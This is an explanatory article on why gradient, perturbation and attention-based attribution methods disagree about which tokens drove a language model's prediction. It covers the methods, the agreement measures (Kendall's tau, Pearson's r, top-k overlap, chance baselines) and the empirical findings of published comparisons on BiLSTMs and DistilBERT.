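# Why gradient, perturbation and attention methods disagree about which words drove a language model's prediction

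## How the three families of methods score the words of a text

Attribution methods are procedures for finding which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For example, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran a sentiment classifier on a movie review containing the words "i finally watched the movie what a waste of time". The classifier outputs a number near 1 for a favourable text and near 0 for an unfavourable one, and it gave this review 0.01. An attribution method can be used to look for the words that made the output so low.

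Each method gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score meant to reflect how much it influenced the prediction. The list of scores is called an attribution. Gradient methods compute the scores from the derivative of the output with respect to each token. Perturbation methods change or remove tokens and measure how the output changes. Attention-based methods take the scores from the attention weights that the model computes while making the prediction. For the same model, text and prediction, the three families often rank the words differently, and sometimes the rankings have almost nothing in common.

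Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for a model $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$ as a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The baseline is a reference input that represents absence. They require one because holding a cause responsible means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. An all-black picture is a natural baseline for images, but text has no natural equivalent, and practitioners variously use vectors of zeros, mask tokens or padding tokens (the filler that brings short texts up to a common length). Some of the methods below have no explicit baseline, but Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every additive method relies on a reference point, at least implicitly.

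An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. "Waste" is a plausible top word for the review above, since a human reader would pick it too, but that is no evidence that the classifier relied on it. An implausible attribution may also be faithful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Their method highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the attribution was probably faithful, and it exposed a defect in the data. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that model developers,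 who want to understand and improve a model, need faithfulness far more than plausibility.

### The two kinds of model

The main comparisons on text use two kinds of model. The simpler is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions. In Jain and Wallace's sentiment classifier, each word becomes an embedding, a vector of 300 numbers, and the BiLSTM turns the embeddings into one hidden state $h_t$ per position. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a positive weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights summing to 1, and the last layer computes the prediction from the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

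The other kind is the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer has attention in every layer. Each token's vector receives a weighted sum of the vectors of all the tokens, and a further non-linear step follows. Several attention "heads" compute such sums in parallel, with different weights. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. DistilBERT has six layers of twelve heads, so for a text of 20 tokens it computes 72 tables of 20 × 20 weights, while the BiLSTM computes only 20 weights.

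### Gradient methods

Write $f_c(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ for the model's output for class $c$, where $x_i$ is now the embedding of token $i$. The plain gradient method scores the token by

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c \rVert_2 .$$

The gradient has as many entries as the embedding, and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) reduces them to one number. This number is the rate at which the output changes when the embedding moves a tiny distance in the direction that changes the output most. It is never negative, so it does not distinguish words that pushed the output towards class $c$ from words that pushed it away.

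The idea came to text from image classifiers, where Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a class's score with respect to each pixel to map how sensitive the score was to each part of the picture. Unlike a picture with a slightly altered pixel, which is still a picture, a slightly altered word embedding generally corresponds to no word. The method is still used on much larger models. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores the tokens of a prompt to a LLaMA model by the norm of such a gradient, using the score of one candidate next token as the output.

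Gradient times input replaces the norm with a dot product:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c \cdot x_i .$$

Gradient times input is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, and it can be positive or negative. Bastings and Filippova call the plain gradient a measure of sensitivity and gradient times input a measure of saliency. A model may be very sensitive to changes at a position even though the word there contributed little to the output.

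Method names in the literature are sometimes misleading. Jain and Wallace use "gradient" to mean the derivative with respect to the word's entry in a one-hot vector (a vector with a 1 for the word that is present and 0 for every other word in the vocabulary). By the chain rule, this derivative equals the gradient with respect to the word's embedding times the embedding itself. They take the absolute value and hold the attention weights fixed while differentiating, so their scores are unsigned gradient-times-input scores that leave out any effect a word has through the attention weights.

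Both methods use the slope at the input itself, and the slope there can be zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from then on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for having raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

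$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, Integrated Gradients scores add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline, a property called completeness.

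For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding as the baseline. They concede that it is not a valid input, since no word has that embedding. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector represents the limiting case of an unimportant word.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) set out DeepLIFT in detail. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it does not use a path between them. It records every unit's activation on the input and on the baseline. Then it works back from the output, and its basic rule for non-linear units replaces the derivative with the difference in the unit's output divided by the difference in its input. In the flat example this ratio is not zero, and DeepLIFT too assigns the input a score of 1. Its scores also satisfy completeness.

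### Perturbation methods

Leave-one-out is the simplest of all the methods. It scores a token by

$$f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without token } i).$$

There are several ways to run the model without a word. Jain and Wallace delete the word and score it by how much the output probabilities change, in either direction. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) replaces it with a placeholder for unknown words. Another option is to keep the word's position and set its embedding to zero.

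LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many words at a time. It generates variants of the text, each with a random subset of the words missing, runs the model on all of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. If $z'$ is the vector of ones and zeros that marks the words present in a variant $z$, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

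and the coefficients $w$ are the scores. $D$ is a distance between the variant and the original (cosine distance, for text), so variants close to the original count for more, and the width $\sigma$ settles how fast their influence fades. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words that may get a non-zero score. In their version each distinct word is one feature, so "movie", which occurs three times in the review above, would get a single score.

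Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In words: add the tokens one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. Take the two-word text "not bad" with invented outputs: 0.5 for the empty text, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.7 for both. "Not" changes the output by −0.1 if it comes first and by +0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. The score of "bad" is the average of −0.4 and +0.3, or −0.05. The two add up to 0.2, which is the output on the full text minus the output on the empty one. (Leave-one-out would give 0.6 and 0.3.)

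Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. The theorem does not specify what $v(S)$ should be. A language model has no built-in way to process a text with absent tokens, so a baseline is again needed to replace them.

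A text of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, so exact computation is rarely practical. KernelSHAP, from the same paper, gets the same values out of a regression like LIME's with no cap on the number of words and a different weighting. A subset of size $|S|$ gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} .$$

For 20 tokens, this weight is 0.05 for a text missing one token and about one millionth for a text missing half of them. A text with only one token left also gets 0.05, whereas LIME's kernel gives it less weight than any text closer to the original. The regression yields the exact Shapley values when run over all subsets, but in practice users run it on a sample of them.

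### Attention weights and attention rollout

Raw attention scores each word in the BiLSTM classifier by its attention weight $\alpha_t$. However, the weights apply to hidden states, and the hidden state at "waste" also carries information from the words around it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a word can also affect the output through the recurrent state and the memory cell. The calculation doesn't involve a class $c$, so the weights are the same whether one wants to know which words supported "negative" or which supported "positive", and they are never below zero.

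The mixing is much worse in a transformer. After one layer, the vector at each position is a blend of several tokens, and the next layer's attention weights apply to these blends. A large weight on position 5 in the last layer therefore applies to the blend at that position, which may not come mainly from the fifth token. Abnar and Zuidema saw this effect in a six-layer transformer that they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Only the first couple of layers had distinct attention patterns, and the weights in higher layers were close to uniform. Getting one score per input token requires tracing the weights back through all the layers.

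Attention rollout, one of the two methods that they proposed for this, first averages the heads of each layer into a single matrix $W$. A transformer layer also adds each token's old vector to the new one (the residual connection), and rollout represents this by mixing in the identity matrix $I$. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)} .$$

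Each entry of $\tilde{A}$ is a sum over paths. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) illustrates this with two layers and three tokens. Suppose that token 1 has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three tokens in the second layer, and that those tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.4 on token 2 in the first layer. The score of token 2 is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.34. A classifier like DistilBERT bases its prediction on the final vector of a special classification token at the start of the input, so the scores come from that token's row of $\tilde{A}$.

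Rollout treats the attention weights as if they were proportions of information passed on. It leaves out the content of the vectors and the non-linear step in each layer, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that it rests on many simplifying assumptions. In models that generate text from left to right, where a token can attend only to earlier ones, it also favours early words unless the user corrects for this.

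### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Runs for a text of *n* tokens | Choices left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Derivatives | One forward, one backward | Which norm |
| Gradient times input | Derivatives | One forward, one backward | Whether to keep the sign |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | Baseline, number of steps |
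| DeepLIFT | Internal activations | Two forward, one backward | Baseline, propagation rule |
| Leave-one-out | Outputs only | *n* + 1 forward | How to remove a token |
| LIME | Outputs only | One forward per variant | How to remove a token, kernel width, number of variants, cap on words |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only | 2ⁿ subsets | What stands in for absent tokens |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only | One forward per sampled subset, with a single baseline | What stands in for absent tokens, sample size |
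| Raw attention | Attention weights | One forward | Layer and head, if there are several |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights of all layers | One forward | How to merge heads, which row to read |

Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for methods that needed one. They gave LIME 1,000 variants of each text and treated each token as a separate feature. For attention, they used the rollout scores of the classification token in the last layer for DistilBERT, and the raw attention weights for the BiLSTM. Instead of KernelSHAP, they used Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two faster approximations to Shapley values that build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

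## What it means for two attributions to agree

Two methods rarely give a token the same number, because their units differ. An attention weight is a share of 1, a gradient norm is a rate of change, and a Shapley value is an amount of output. Researchers therefore compare attributions using measures that ignore the units. There are about a dozen such measures, and two attributions can be almost identical by one and close to opposite by another.

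### Correlations over all the tokens

Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau, and Neely and colleagues followed them. Tau looks at every pair of tokens. A pair is concordant if both methods put the same token of the two higher, and discordant if they put different ones higher. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ tokens,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. (Tied pairs count for neither side, and some versions of the formula correct for them.)

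Spearman's correlation works with the distance between a token's two ranks. If $d_i$ is that distance for token $i$, and there are no ties,

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Pearson's $r$ uses the scores themselves. For scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

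Multiplying all of one method's scores by ten doesn't change $r$, so the units don't matter. Squaring them changes $r$, but if they are all positive, it doesn't change tau or Spearman's correlation, because the order stays the same.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, give a toy example in which these measures come apart. Two methods explain why a classifier rated a seven-word sentence as favourable:

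| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | .01 | .02 | .03 | .04 | .05 | .06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | .06 | .05 | .04 | .03 | .02 | .01 | .80 |

Seven tokens make 21 pairs. The 15 pairs among the first six words are all discordant, because A's scores rise from left to right while B's fall. The other six pairs each contain "great", which both methods put first, so they are concordant. Tau is therefore (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. For Spearman's correlation, the rank distances are 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 0. Their squares add up to 70, so the correlation is 1 − 420/336 = −0.25. Pearson's $r$ is 0.99, because "great" is far above the average in both lists and every other word is somewhat below it.

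Most people who saw the two lists would conclude that the methods agree that the prediction came from "great". Tau is negative only because of words that both methods score low. Jain and Wallace had already noticed that small changes among low-scoring words strongly affect tau. Jukić and colleagues add that the top of the ranking is also unstable when the leading scores are close, and they recommend $r$ instead of tau.

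### Tau and Pearson's r on real models

To see how much the choice matters in practice, Jukić and colleagues computed both measures for a BiLSTM and for DistilBERT on four classification tasks. Two were sentiment tasks, with full film reviews (IMDB) and single sentences (SST). The other two were to tell subjective from objective snippets about films (SUBJ) and questions about people from questions about things (TREC). The methods were DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP. These are the averages over all six pairs of methods and five training runs:

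| Texts | BiLSTM, tau | BiLSTM, *r* | DistilBERT, tau | DistilBERT, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .52 | .66 | .18 | .31 |
| SST | .50 | .65 | .15 | .28 |
| TREC | .37 | .52 | .18 | .35 |
| IMDB | .47 | .72 | .18 | .36 |

The BiLSTM averages are inflated because one of the six pairs, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, correlates perfectly. Without that pair, the average tau on IMDB falls from .47 to .36.

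Pearson's $r$ is higher than tau in every row, which Jukić and colleagues take as a sign that tau harshly penalises trivial differences between tokens of about equal importance. However, tau tends to be closer to zero than $r$ even when there are no such near-ties. For two variables with a joint normal distribution, $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so an $r$ of 0.60 corresponds to a tau of 0.41. In a simulation in *Statistical dependence* (Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve, 2018), 500 points from a normal distribution had an $r$ of −0.53 and a tau of −0.37.

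Comparing DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM gives a rough check on this argument. On SST, their $r$ was .54, which the formula converts to a tau of .36, and the measured tau was .35. On SUBJ, the formula gives .44 and the measured tau was .43. The difference in scale therefore explains nearly the whole gap between $r$ and tau on these two tasks. The measured tau was further below the formula's value on TREC (.15 against .21) and IMDB (.28 against .41). IMDB reviews are much longer than the other texts and contain many more unimportant words, so the explanation Jukić and colleagues offer may well be right for IMDB. The check is only rough because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and attribution scores are not normally distributed.

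A few large scores can also dominate $r$, which is a standard objection to it. In the Rashomon example, removing the word "great" takes $r$ from 0.99 to exactly −1, because B's score for each remaining word is 0.07 minus A's. When Tjøstheim and colleagues added three outliers to their 500 points, $r$ moved from −0.53 to −0.36, while tau moved from −0.37 to −0.35 and Spearman's correlation from −0.52 to −0.49. In *Testing for changes in Kendall's Tau*, Dehling, Vogel and colleagues (2012) prefer tau for financial data because such data often contain extreme values, which make $r$ a less efficient estimator. An attribution with one or two large scores and dozens of tiny ones has a similar distribution.

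Whether the dominance is a fault depends on the question. If the question is only whether both methods point to "great", 0.99 is the right answer, but it gives no information about which word came second.

### Agreement on the top tokens

Users of attributions usually look at only a few top words, and several measures do the same. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined six measures after asking data scientists what they regard as disagreement. Four of them compare the sets $T_A$ and $T_B$ of the $k$ highest-scored features (on text, the features are words):

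- Feature agreement is the share of top features that the methods have in common, $|T_A \cap T_B|/k$.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if both methods give it the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.

The other two measures, Spearman's correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any set of features the user cares about, and on text Krishna and colleagues compute them over all the words. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order. Without ties, a pairwise agreement of $P$ means a tau of $2P - 1$, so it contains the same information as tau. For the Rashomon sentence, $P$ is 6/21, or 0.29.

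The result of a top-$k$ measure can depend heavily on $k$. For the Rashomon sentence, feature agreement is 1 at $k = 1$, 0.25 at $k = 4$, 0.6 at $k = 5$ and 1 again at $k = 7$, where both lists include every word. Rank agreement at $k = 5$ is 0.2, because only "great" has the same rank in both lists. "Movie" and "Japanese" are in both top fives but swap fourth and fifth place, so neither counts. A softer variant from the same paper deducts $1/k$ of a shared feature's credit for each rank of difference, which raises the result to 0.52.

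Choosing the top features requires a convention for negative scores. Krishna and colleagues rank features by absolute value, so a word that counted strongly against the predicted class can be among the top features. Other researchers rank by signed score, which puts the same word at the bottom of the list.

Another common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens shared by the two top sets by the number that appear in at least one of them. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applies it to the top 20 tokens. If feature agreement is $F$, the Jaccard index is $F/(2-F)$, so a feature agreement of 0.6 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.43. The two measures rank pairs of methods identically on a given text, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge how much the methods agree.

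Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off by averaging feature agreement at $k = 1$, $k = 2$ and so on down the list, with more weight on the top. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used it and the Jaccard index to compare repeated runs of one SHAP procedure on tabular data. In one of their examples, two runs on the same rejected loan application had none of their top three features in common. They found that the Euclidean distance between two lists of scores (the square root of the summed squared differences) can be small even when the top features have changed. For the Rashomon sentence, rank-biased overlap with their weights is 0.76, but two random rankings of seven words would score 0.66 on average.

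### What chance alone would give

In the text experiment of Krishna and colleagues, $k$ was 11, about a quarter of the average text's length, so the average text had about 44 words. If two methods, A and B, ranked those words at random, each of A's top 11 words would have an 11 in 44 chance of being in B's top 11, and feature agreement would average 25%. Rank agreement also requires a word to have the same position in both rankings. The chance of that is 1 in 44, so rank agreement would average about 2%.

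| Measure | Average for random rankings | With 44 words and *k* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, Spearman, Pearson | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 1/2 | .50 |
| Feature agreement | *k*/*n* | .25 |
| Sign agreement, if signs are random too | *k*/2*n* | .13 |
| Rank agreement | 1/*n* | .02 |
| Signed rank agreement, if signs are random too | 1/2*n* | .01 |
| Jaccard index | about *k*/(2*n* − *k*) | .14 |

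A rank agreement of 0.10 is therefore more than four times the chance level, even though it looks low, while a pairwise rank agreement of 0.55 is barely above its own chance level. When $k$ is fixed, the chance level of the top-$k$ measures also changes with the length of the text. At $k = 11$, two random rankings of a 22-word text would share half of their top words on average.

The averages also hide a lot of variation between texts. For a single text of 20 tokens, random rankings produce a tau between about −0.32 and 0.32 in 95% of cases, so one value in that range is weak evidence of agreement or disagreement. Averages over hundreds of texts are much more reliable.

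Some measures already correct for chance agreement. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), for example, compares the top features of several models of traffic scenes using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For two methods with the same $k$, kappa equals $(F - k/n)/(1 - k/n)$. A feature agreement of 0.5 in the 44-word text would give a kappa of 0.33.

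Better-than-chance agreement is a weak test, because two methods that both happened to score nouns highly would pass it even if neither method's scores reflected anything about the model.

### How many tokens to compare

A fixed $k$ can also be too large for a text. If only two words are important and $k$ is 5, the comparison includes three that hardly matter. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) instead let each attribution determine its own $k$ by selecting the peaks in its scores. A token is a peak if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the average for the text. In the Rashomon sentence, "great" is the only peak for both methods (if the missing neighbour at the end counts as lower), so $k$ is 1 and the methods agree completely.

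The test used natural language inference, where a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The model was a DistilBERT with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.89, and the test set had 9,824 sentence pairs. Human annotators had marked the words they considered most important, about four per pair. The six attribution methods were LIME, Partition SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values), plain gradient, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input.

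To measure agreement, Kamp and colleagues computed the share of methods that selected each token, then averaged these shares over all tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods, the result ranges from 0.5, when they have no token in common, to 1. It equals $(1 + J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index, so a value of 0.61 corresponds to a Jaccard index of only 0.22.

With a fixed $k$, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed most with each other, especially when $k$ was small. Every pair with gradient times input or the unmultiplied Integrated Gradients was among those that agreed least. Dynamic $k$ mainly helped these two methods. It raised agreement by 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.01 for Integrated Gradients compared with $k = 1$, but by only 0.02 and 0.01 compared with $k = 4$, the human average. It gave no gain over fixed values of $k$ above 5.

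Even these small gains may not be real, because methods that select more tokens overlap more by chance. Dynamic $k$ selected an average of 7.3 tokens per text for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. The same researchers checked for chance overlap a year later, in a study on phrases.

### Tokens or phrases

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) starts from a 13-token example about shipyard workers. No two methods chose the same top four tokens, and 12 of the 13 tokens appeared in at least one method's top four. Yet most methods highlighted at least one word of "are standing" and at least one of "are unloading". Perhaps the methods agree on which phrases matter and differ only on which word within each phrase matters most.

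With the same task, model and methods as before, they took noun phrases that plain gradient, gradient times input, LIME and Partition SHAP had all hit with at least one of their top four tokens. The most common two-word type was a determiner plus a noun, like "the ships", with 1,963 cases. Plain gradient chose the noun in 1,951 of them. In 899 of those, gradient times input chose the determiner. A token-level measure records a miss in such cases although both methods pointed to the same two words. (The sample can't show how often methods agree on a phrase, because it contains only phrases on which they did.)

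For a broader test, Kamp and colleagues used a parser to split every text into short phrases and counted a phrase as selected if any of its tokens was selected. The average text had 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases. Under dynamic $k$, average agreement between two methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases. The estimated chance levels were 0.54 and 0.57, so agreement would be 0.07 above chance for tokens and 0.12 above chance for phrases.

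But these chance levels assume four selected tokens per text, and dynamic $k$ selects more, so the paper's second baseline is fairer. It shuffles each method's scores within every text, applies dynamic $k$ to the shuffled scores, and compares the selection with the original one. Depending on the method, chance agreement is between 0.56 and 0.60 on tokens and between 0.64 and 0.69 on phrases. The averages over the six methods are about 0.58 and 0.66, so the measured agreement is roughly 0.03 above chance in both cases. Moving from tokens to phrases therefore raised the agreement score mostly because phrases are larger and easier to match by chance.

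The averages hide large differences between methods. LIME and Partition SHAP reached 0.78 on tokens, far above their chance levels of 0.57 and 0.56. The unmultiplied version of Integrated Gradients never beat its shuffled scores, on tokens or on phrases. With a stricter threshold, the average of only the positive scores, $k$ fell to between 3.3 and 4.6 and all six methods did better than their shuffled versions.

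Phrase-level agreement is also not always enough. In a sentiment task, a method that highlights "terrible" in "a terrible film" has found something that a method highlighting "film" has missed. Kamp and colleagues themselves note that the difference between a word and its modifier matters for some tasks.

### Which measure answers which question

A developer who will read only the top five words of each text needs feature agreement at $k = 5$, along with the agreement expected by chance for texts of the same length. Rank agreement is too strict unless the exact order of those words matters. A developer who wants to know whether "not" counted for or against a prediction needs sign agreement, which requires signed scores and therefore excludes raw attention and the plain gradient norm.

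Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation are appropriate when the whole ranking will be used, for example to delete words one by one, starting with the least important. They are poor measures of whether two methods give the same word the highest score, particularly in long texts. Pearson's $r$ is better for that, and recomputing it without the top-scored token shows whether the methods agree on any other words.

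## What the comparisons on text found

The comparison that started the debate, in 2019, tested whether attention weights rank words in the same order as gradients and leave-one-out do. In BiLSTMs, then a standard choice for classifying text, the attention rankings matched the other two only weakly. Later studies added more methods and moved on to transformers, where methods other than attention also disagreed with one another.

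### Attention against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained models for twelve tasks. Seven were two-way classifications, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, posts about hockey from posts about baseball, or the hospital records of diabetes patients from other records. Four were question answering, one on CNN news articles and three on bAbI, a collection of artificial stories in very simple sentences. The last was natural language inference on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The average text length ranged from 8 to 2,188 tokens across the tasks.

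For every test text, they computed tau between the attention weights and the gradient scores, and again between the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores. Besides the BiLSTM, they tested a much simpler "averaging" model, which passes each word's embedding through a small layer on its own. In that model, a hidden state contains information about one word only. These are the average taus for seven of the tasks (a range means that the classes had different averages):

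| Task | Tokens per text | BiLSTM, attention and gradient | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | .08–.13 | .05–.14 | .65–.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 67 | .17 | .11 | .84 |
| CNN questions | 761 | .20 | .16 | .48 |
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | .37 | .30–.31 | .65–.66 |
| SST film sentences | 19 | .38–.40 | .33–.34 | .69 |
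| SNLI sentence pairs | 14 | .36–.42 | .43–.44 | .53–.59 |
| Diabetes records | 1,858 | .38–.47 | .38–.44 | .68 |

The table includes the lowest and highest averages of all twelve tasks. In the BiLSTM, attention correlated with gradients at 0.08 to 0.47 and with leave-one-out at 0.05 to 0.44. In the averaging model, attention correlated with gradients at 0.48 to 0.84. The lowest values come from the hockey-or-baseball task, where the BiLSTM had an F1 score of 0.94, so a poor classifier can't explain them. For the "waste of time" review, tau between attention and gradients was 0.29.

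Every average is positive, so attention carried some information about the other scores, though often too little to detect in a single short text. Tau differed significantly from zero for only about 59% of the SST sentences, compared with practically all of the IMDB reviews, although the two averages are nearly the same. Jain and Wallace attribute this difference to the length of the reviews.

Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much more than attention agreed with either, except on SNLI. The average tau between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients.

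Jain and Wallace used this contrast to answer the objection that the many unimportant words in a text add noise that pushes tau towards zero. They argued that such noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and it did not. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure an effect on the output, so they may put even the unimportant words in a similar order, while the order of dozens of tiny attention weights may be close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other scores only on the top few words.

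They also suggested that the methods agree more when a few words settle the answer, as when a tweet names a drug's side effect or a record mentions diabetes. Their figures support this for the tweets, where attention and leave-one-out correlated at 0.40 in the positive class and 0.29 in the negative one. For diabetes, the correlation was lower in the positive class (0.38) than in the negative one (0.44).

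### Why they held attention fixed

A word can affect the output of these models in two ways. It changes the hidden states, and it changes how much attention each position gets. The last layer works on the weighted average $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, and by the product rule its derivative with respect to the embedding of word $i$ has one part for each route:

$$\frac{\partial h_\alpha}{\partial x_i} = \sum_t \alpha_t \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i} + \sum_t h_t \frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial x_i}.$$

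Jain and Wallace kept only the first sum. An attention heatmap shows one particular set of weights, and they wanted to know how the output would change if a word changed slightly while those weights stayed the same.

The choice makes part of the averaging model's high correlation automatic. In that model, $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, so the first sum reduces to one term, $\alpha_i \, \partial h_i / \partial x_i$. The attention weight is then a factor of the gradient score, so the two are almost bound to correlate. In the BiLSTM, every hidden state depends on every word, so each word's gradient score mixes all the attention weights.

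Leave-one-out doesn't hold attention fixed, because the model computes new attention weights after each deletion. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out was also higher in the averaging model than in the BiLSTM, by about 0.375, so fixed attention doesn't fully explain the difference between the two models. Jain and Wallace attributed the difference to the mixing of words in the BiLSTM's hidden states.

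### Replies to the correlation test

Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights of trained models and found that the output often barely changed. For the "waste of time" review, the median change was 0.006. These classifiers probably made little use of attention. According to Neely and colleagues' summary, Wiegreffe and Pinter built on this point in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), arguing that the case for reading attention as an explanation is stronger when the model needs attention to do its task.

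Neely and colleagues tested how much their own models depended on attention by giving every token the same attention weight. The BiLSTM's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of five datasets. A weak correlation between attention and the other scores is unsurprising for such a model, and we can infer little from it about models that depend on attention. DistilBERT depended on attention far more on some tasks. Its accuracy fell by 10 points on the inference dataset SNLI and by 18 points on MNLI, a more varied inference dataset, but by only 1 or 2 points on film reviews.

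In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) studied only the attention layer and the hidden states it receives, not the original words. They worked at the same time as Jain and Wallace and independently of them. They wanted to know whether the hidden states with the largest attention weights are the ones the model's decision depends on, which is the least one could expect of attention as an explanation.

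Their test removed hidden states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. To remove a hidden state, they set its attention weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so that they again summed to 1. They compared four rankings: a random one, the attention weights, the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight. The texts were product, film and restaurant reviews with five or ten possible ratings, and questions from Yahoo Answers with ten possible topics.

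The attention ranking did better than the random ranking but often much worse than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder (a layer that mixes information between words), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which matches the high correlations in Jain and Wallace's averaging model.

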